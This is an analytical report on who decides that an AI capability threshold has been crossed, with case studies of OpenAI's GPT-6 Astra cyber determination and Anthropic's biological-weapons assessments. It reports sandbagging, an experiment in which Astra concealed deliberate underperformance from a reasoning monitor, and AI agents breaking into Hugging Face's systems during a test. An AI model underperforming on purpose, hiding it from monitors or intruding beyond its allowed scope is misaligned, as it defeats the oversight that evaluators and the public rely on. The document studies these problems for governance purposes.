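# Who decides that a capability threshold has been crossed, and by what procedure

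## What it takes to declare a threshold crossed

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability or performance at which specified duties begin. Companies that build advanced AI set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards the company must have in place. Governments set them in export control rules, which require a licence to export chips above a certain performance, and in rules on pathogen research, which require extra review of experiments likely to make a virus more dangerous.

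No duty begins until someone decides that a given model, chip or experiment has reached the threshold. That decision is the determination, and the adjudicator is whoever has the authority to make it. The declaration is the announcement of the determination to the public or to an authority, which can come weeks later or not at all. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own association, acknowledged in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that how to make the determination was still an open question in February 2025.

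### The parts of the decision

Declaring a threshold crossed requires a written threshold, a proxy test, someone who decides and a duty that follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company runs automated tests as proxies and sets an indicative threshold for each, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the threshold has been crossed, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the panel's recommendation.

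At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, it must also have them during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. But the same "if-then" commitments are also a key part of other companies' frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

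A model can pass an indicative threshold on a test without crossing the capability threshold. Suppose a company writes 100 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, finds that practising virologists average 40, and makes 40 its indicative threshold. A new model that scores 55 has passed it, and evidently knows a lot about why cell cultures fail. But the capability threshold concerns whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon, and the company has not tested novices. Their success would also depend on getting the materials, having the manual skill, and knowing which questions to ask.

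The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that a model can also fail a test of one step towards a weapon, such as coming up with the idea, and still help with steps that nobody tested. Developers can reduce this problem by simulating a large part of the threat. For example, they can give novices a harmless version of the laboratory work, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Such trials are slow, and somebody still has to decide how large a difference matters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that before anyone can design the right tests for a threshold that contains the word "meaningfully", they have to quantify the word and decide which weapons are in scope.

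### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

Some rules avoid this translation by stating the threshold as a number. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations). Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting to the US government at 10^26 FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats both figures as proxies for capability.

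A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records, and two people doing the calculation should get similar results. But a small, efficiently trained model can have a dangerous ability and fall below a compute threshold, while large harmless models exceed it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum regards compute as at best a first filter.

A threshold defined in words comes closer to describing what people fear than a benchmark score does, but people can disagree about when a model has crossed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect from it, so the same model can meet OpenAI's threshold but not yet Google DeepMind's. Most companies still define their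 thresholds in words. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, with xAI and Magic unusual in relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

A threshold can also combine measurement and judgment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way a model can reach the threshold for automated research is if AI progress runs at double the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without much AI help. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This second condition requires judgment because it can't be measured directly.

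### Crossed, not crossed, cannot rule it out

If the evidence is good, the adjudicator can find either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, which is called a rule-out. Often the evidence supports neither finding, and the adjudicator can honestly say only "we cannot rule it out".

A duty either applies or it does not, so inconclusive evidence has to count for one side. The burden of proof determines which side by fixing who must produce the evidence and who wins if there is not enough. If the company must show that its model falls short of the threshold, an inconclusive result leaves the company bound by the duty. The adjudicator then makes a precautionary determination, treating the threshold as reached because nobody can rule it out. If a regulator or critic must instead show that the model has reached the threshold, the company is free to release the model with the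 same test scores.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a similar finding about its model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, and later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

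OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more research, but this postpones the finding without settling the burden of proof. If the model is in use during that research, the public bears the risk of a missed crossing. A company that holds the model back while testing continues already accepts some of the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination.

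### Why a failed test proves little

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task in testing is capable of it, but when a model fails, testers learn only that this version failed with the prompts and tools they used. OpenAI regards its own testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's assessment is inherently incomplete, because what a model can do depends partly on who is eliciting its capabilities.

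Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. Safety training makes models refuse dangerous requests, so testers use a variant that seldom refuses. They connect it to tools and to software that lets it plan and retry, and they may train it further on the subject if outsiders will be able to do the same. These choices greatly affect the results. The evaluation group Apollo Research observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

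Companies do make mistakes in their evaluations. In a review of its first year under its policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities to be low. That may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence besides the company's word.

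A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. And elicitation keeps improving after the test, so an ability that was out of reach at launch may be within reach months later. The usual remedy for both problems is a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds on capability and deciding conservatively. The Google DeepMind paper describes developers setting the pass mark short of the real threshold, by a margin measured in computing power or months.

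Saturation causes a different problem. An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. Developers often rule out a biological risk by comparison with human experts. The Frontier Model Forum explains that if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, that counts as evidence that the barrier remains. Developers can no longer make this argument once scores reach expert level, but as the virology example showed, a high score does not establish that the threshold has been crossed either. The adjudicator cannot rule out a crossing until someone builds a harder test or runs a trial with human subjects.

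Better elicitation also makes evaluations saturate sooner. A company that tests diligently will lose the ability to rule out a crossing sooner than a company that tests lazily. This is awkward for any procedure that accepts a low score as proof that a model is below the threshold.

### How probable is probable enough

If certainty is rarely available, the adjudicator needs to know how probable a crossing must be before declaring one. Decision theory has a standard answer. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, such as a delayed release or unnecessary safeguards, and *M* the loss from a missed crossing. Correct decisions incur no additional loss.

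An adjudicator who declares is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of declaring is (1 − *p*)*F*. An adjudicator who holds off is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pM*. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and so the rule is to declare when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a missed crossing would be nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 19. The adjudicator should then declare a crossing if the probability that it has happened is above 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, declaring has an expected loss of 0.9 and holding off has an expected loss of 1.9, so declaring is better. At 3%, the expected losses are 0.97 and 0.57, so holding off is better. At exactly 5%, both are 0.95.

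When the probability of a crossing is just above the 5% line, about nineteen in twenty declarations will be false alarms, even if companies follow the rule correctly. So a company that declares a crossing and later finds there was none has not necessarily made a mistake.

The formula is older than any AI safety framework. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) revisited the already familiar problem of how a classifier should act when one kind of error is worse than the other, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same fraction for approving industrial processes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the reasoning to the release of AI models. In its example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds.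 If the harmful behaviour occurs at a rate of one in a hundred, the regulator needs a sample of at least 915 with no failures before allowing release. At one in ten thousand, the required sample is 92,097, which is beyond existing practice, so a regulator can set a standard of proof that sounds moderate but that no available test could meet.

The rule also shows who bears the burden of proof. If the two errors are equally bad, the line is at 50% and neither side has an advantage. As *M* grows, the line falls and the burden shifts to whoever claims the model is still below the threshold. The rule also gives "we cannot rule it out" a usable meaning. Taken literally, the phrase covers even a one-in-a-million chance, but with the values above it should mean a chance of more than 5%.

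Someone has to estimate *p*, *F* and *M*. No test measures *p*, and two experts looking at the same results might estimate it at 2% and 20%, which fall on opposite sides of the line. *F* and *M* depend on whose losses they include, so a company that counts only its own losses will draw a different line from a government that counts everyone's.

### Three kinds of regime

Under a company safety framework, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that made it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must weigh mixed evidence against a threshold written mostly in words, and Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive. If they find that the model has crossed the threshold,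 the company must then decide whether its safeguards make it acceptable to release the model anyway, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes. Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on their own internal tests.

Deciding whether a product crosses an export control threshold is fairly routine. A government publishes a list of controlled goods with technical limits, such as performance limits on advanced chips, and exporters compare their products with it. In the United States, exporters ordinarily do this themselves, which is called self-classification, but they can ask the Commerce Department for an official ruling if they are unsure. There is seldom much doubt about how fast a chip runs. Officials make the hard judgement earlier, when they choose which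 quantity to limit and where to set the limit. Manufacturers that know the limit can design products that fall just below it.

In research on dangerous pathogens, deciding whether an experiment crosses the threshold requires a forecast. The scientist proposing the experiment, a review committee at the scientist's institution and the funding agency may all help decide whether it can reasonably be expected to produce a more transmissible or more lethal virus. If it can, the work needs further review and stricter precautions, and the agency may decline to fund it. The threshold is defined in words, as in the company frameworks, but those deciding have no test score to compare with it, because the only direct test is to do the experiment.

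## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical level for cyberattack, 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, the higher of the two levels in its framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can follow this determination more closely than most because OpenAI published its rule well in advance, its doubts in August, and much of its evidence in September.

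### Who makes the finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires automated tests on every model it covers before release. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects their interpretation. The Safety Advisory Group then decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that deeper research is needed. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide that the model has not crossed the capability threshold, and no further steps are required. The deeper research, which the framework calls a "deep dive", can include attempts by human experts to misuse the model or an assessment by an outside organisation.

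Test scores inform the determination, but it "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The group can therefore discount a flawed test, but nobody can work out from the scores alone what the finding should have been. The framework has no rule for an inconclusive deep dive.

Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, approves or rejects the group's advice. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word when members disagree. Leadership can decide without the group, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

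Outsiders have no vote, but the group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI also commits to bringing in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Employees can request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

Accounts differ on who was doing the preparatory work when Astra came up for assessment. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded in July 2026 the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

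### Two ways to reach Critical

A zero-day is a flaw in software that its maker does not know about and so has not fixed, and an exploit is a working way of using a flaw. A hardened system is one with extra defences against attack. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, a model equipped with tools can find zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
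- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

The High level, one below Critical, covers models that automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. The first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Its release led to a dispute about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

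Much of the difference between the two levels therefore depends on how many systems count as "many", which defences make a target hardened, and which systems count as critical, none of which OpenAI specifies. It gives a more concrete reason for the higher level, which is that a single attacker with such a model could break into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure, using methods that defenders had never seen.

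When OpenAI announced its finding, it gave both the full definition and a plainer version, in which Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The plainer version is a little easier to satisfy, because the systems don't have to be critical and a person may apparently help as long as they don't direct every step. It follows the definition's first condition, but OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met.

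### From doubt to release in 27 days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyberattack skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in affected its development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two immediate measures. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training.

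On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and did not publish scores. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, encrypted and restricted access to the model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

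OpenAI reported that by 18 August some Astra training and testing was running under the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and OpenAI said the stricter research environments caused "great cost and delays".

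OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It described the larger runs it had held back as training for future versions of Astra, so it resumed work on Astra's successors four days before it announced, on 1 September, that Astra itself was Critical. It released Astra on 3 September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

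OpenAI also announced on 1 September that it had found Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The framework allows the release of a model at the Critical level if its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cyberattack features to a small group of testers.

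OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards that accompanied the release, attributes this second finding to a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership. The card's only account of who found that Astra had reached Critical is "we determined". OpenAI's announcements in August and September do not mention any review by the board's committee.

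### Did OpenAI halt development?

For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but never all of it. Whether it complied depends on when the duty began and on what counts as specifying these safeguards and controls.

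If the duty began with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because its new controls were in place by then. The defence is weaker if the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out a crossing, because some training continued in the following weeks while OpenAI was still working out and installing the controls. The framework gives some support to the earlier date, since it requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it. But that passage does not mention a halt.

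It is also unclear whether OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. The framework has an appendix of security controls for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August and September 2026 the company described many measures, including isolated test environments, monitoring of all tool use and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. These measures are substantial, and OpenAI calls them requirements, but its descriptions are too general for an outsider to check whether a later Critical model complied.

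A company can also avoid a halt by delaying its finding, because the halt starts with the finding and the company decides when to make it. It can suspect a crossing, build the safeguards while development continues at a reduced pace, and make the finding once a halt is no longer necessary. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed its finding for this reason. It published its suspicion within a day, though it could have said nothing, and spent the next 25 days gathering evidence that it did not have on 7 August. But nothing in the framework would prevent a company with worse motives from delaying its finding to avoid a halt.

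OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it apparently did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August and that most of the document dated back to 2023. When OpenAI announced the finding two weeks later, it linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the page that introduced the April 2025 version. The company had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but OpenAI (2026) said that document explained how its practices fit California and EU law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

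"Expect" is weaker than a promise. Because OpenAI kept the old text, nobody can accuse it of moving the threshold just before deciding whether Astra had crossed it. But the old text didn't set out the response. The update could have done so, and without it OpenAI had to design the response in a few weeks, after it already had the model.

### The automated tests

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting. This is Astra's most striking result, but also among the least informative. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score, meaning that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

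Even without contamination, the score would be weak evidence about whether the model had reached the Critical level. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the change that fixed it, and it earns full credit if one attempt in five succeeds. The target also lacks some of the defences of a complete browser. The first condition for Critical is harder to meet because it concerns flaws that nobody has found yet.

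To address the contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The new test provides better evidence because Astra could not have recalled these flaws. Astra achieved full control of the target far more often than Sol did, with much less output. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

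Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. OpenAI says that other layers of defence surround this software. On a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

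These comparisons show that Astra is much better than its predecessor, which OpenAI had rated High, but not where Critical begins. The system card gives an indicative threshold for each test in biology, where OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. For cyberattack, it gives scores but no indicative threshold for Critical. The finding therefore rested mainly on judgment, above all on how OpenAI's experts interpreted the results of two longer tests against real software.

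### The browser and the kernel

In these longer tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used and hardened product, and common research tools. Up to 64 copies of the model could work on parts of the problem at once. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Researchers normally do both when working with an AI model, so the rule matters for a definition that excludes human help.

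One target was a web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the defences that ordinary users have. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Only the second result counts, because the first target was weaker than the definition requires. Telling Astra to try again on a different version was a small human intervention that made the task harder, though a strict reader might still object to it.

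The other target was the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. Within 12 hours Astra had found several zero-days and built an exploit that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the machine first, so the exploit is only one stage of an intrusion. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had combined several flaws, but in the system card it described an exploit that used one.

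OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some systems may remain unpatched. That is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well defended the targets were. The card also describes the targets as "including" a browser and a kernel, which leaves open whether Astra tried others and failed.

### Irregular's results

OpenAI had one outside company, the security laboratory Irregular, test Astra's cyberattack capabilities, and published a summary in the system card. Irregular's own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for Sol. The suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty.

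| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the predictions of difficulty are rough. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the highest difficulty category, which contains only seven. Astra nonetheless found serious zero-days in real products. One gave it control of the server process in a widely used database system, and another let an app on an up-to-date phone alter text messages that it only had permission to read.

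Irregular also found a flaw in a common browser that let Astra run its own code, but the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, was switched off for the test. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. In a separate set of ten simulated multi-stage operations, Astra succeeded at least once on nine. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, though its ability to evade detection was about the same as Sol's.

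Overall, Irregular considers that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Does this amount to "many"?

The second half of that judgment fits poorly with a definition that mentions hardened systems in both of its conditions. OpenAI reports success against two hardened products, and Irregular reports none. The simplest explanation is that they use "hardened" differently. OpenAI may count a browser in its normal configuration as hardened, while Irregular may reserve "fully hardened" for something tougher. They may also have put in different amounts of effort. OpenAI let dozens of copies of Astra work for up to 29 hours at a stretch, and Irregular does not state its limits. Neither published enough to establish why their results differ.

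Taken literally, the first condition requires much more than OpenAI has shown in public. Two products are not obviously "many". Even if OpenAI had picked them at random from all hardened critical systems and tried no others, a model that could break into only 22% of such systems would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding on both (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). So two successes cannot rule out that Astra fails against most hardened targets. And the choice was surely not random, because a browser and a kernel are standard targets for this kind of research, with plenty of published work for a model to learn from.

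Browsers and operating systems, however, have some of the strongest defences of any ordinary software, and a model that can break into them can probably break into many systems that receive less attention. The zero-days that Irregular and OpenAI found in databases, phones and internal tools show that Astra's ability extends beyond one kind of product. Tests also give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so an attacker with more time or better tools might get further than either group of testers did.

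The rule for deciding under uncertainty also supports declaring a crossing. If a missed crossing is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, OpenAI should declare once the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%. A sceptic who reads "many" strictly might put the probability at 30% and would still have to agree with the declaration. OpenAI could easily have defended a precautionary determination on this evidence. It went further and stated that Astra meets the threshold, which is a plausible reading but not the only one.

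A model's ability to hide what it can do makes rule-outs less reliable, but it doesn't undermine a positive finding, because a model can't fake a working exploit against real software. In the same system card, OpenAI ruled out that Astra had reached even the High level for AI self-improvement, partly because it scored 78% on a test of debugging research experiments, below the indicative threshold. OpenAI also tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and conceal this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

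Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result does not show that the model held back in the self-improvement tests. But it weakens every finding that depends on a low score. Under the procedure, a low score is enough reason to take no further action, although for a model like Astra a low score is less reliable evidence than a high one.

### A government check, three months later

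On 7 August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. The system card contains no result from the institute on whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

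Evidence bearing on that question came on 1 December, 89 days after the release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. The institute had given this network, Zero Energy, stronger security than its earlier ranges and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

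EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Progress over the year had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended range, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts when AI Security Institute staff tested it.

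The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyberattack safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute still concluded that the results show a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

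The result is most useful for judging the second condition, an attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's browser and kernel tests had covered single products, and Irregular's simulated operations did not necessarily involve hardened targets. Zero Energy is closer to what the condition describes, although it is a simulation. Because GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on this network at least 76% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all used this one.

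A test after release can support a company's earlier finding, and this one used one of the models that OpenAI had rated. If OpenAI had instead ruled out Critical in September, the same test would have cast serious doubt on that finding, but only after the public had used the model for three months under weaker safeguards. A failed attack in December would not have shown that OpenAI was wrong to declare Critical, because better elicitation might still have succeeded. The result also does not bear on OpenAI's decision that Astra was safe enough to release, because that decision depended on safeguards that the institute had turned off.

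## Biological weapons thresholds that companies could not rule out, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI could declare that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack because Astra had broken into real software. Companies cannot run an equivalent test for biological weapons, because they would have to ask novices to build one and see whether the model helped. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model without knowing whether it had crossed a biological weapons threshold, and all three added safeguards anyway. Anthropic did so under a written rule that required it to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not rule that out.

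### Anthropic's rule before 2026

Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model below the threshold needed only Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard. A model that crossed it needed the ASL-3 Standard, which adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model by groups such as criminals and terrorists.

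Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

A model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in elicitation. Staff had to identify the most likely routes to a catastrophe and show with tests that the model lacked the skills those routes require. They had to test a version without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the scores might rise before the next assessment.

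The results went into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether Anthropic had shown that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it had not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, by applying ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need stronger ones.

The rule therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to release a model with ordinary safeguards. But the two executives judged how strong the case had to be, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Before a release, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about its policy, but they did not need approval from either.

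### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. Most of its tests can only rule a capability out, because they cover skills that are necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Ruling a capability in is much harder and typically takes a trial with human subjects.

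Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic gave the control group only basic internet resources because the internet is the most accessible alternative to an AI model. Other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

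The control group scored 25% on average. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63%, and participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%. Anthropic divided the Opus 4 group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 2.53. In its threat analysis, it had estimated that risk was acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 and that significant additional risk began at 5. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

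That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. The averages had margins of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the control group's true average was 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would give an uplift of 2.86, which is above the threshold. Participants also had only two days, while Anthropic's definition allows an attacker up to a year. On the other hand, every participant ran into critical failures, and Anthropic regards written plans as a much weaker proxy than laboratory work.

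The trial could hardly have shown that Opus 4 was over the threshold, either. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

Anthropic's other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Acceptable up to 2.8 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
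| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the lower and upper lines on the other. On the knowledge questions, it scored well below the line and slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic doubted that the grading was reliable. A virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, was no longer informative because the previous model had already beaten the average expert on it.

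The finding on Sonnet 4 is harder to justify. Both of its virology scores fell between the lower and upper lines, where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic nonetheless ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, noting that it remained below the upper line. Remaining below that line is not enough under a rule that requires a case for safety. Anthropic did have other evidence, including the lower uplift and Deloitte's judgment that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor, so the finding may well be correct. But the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

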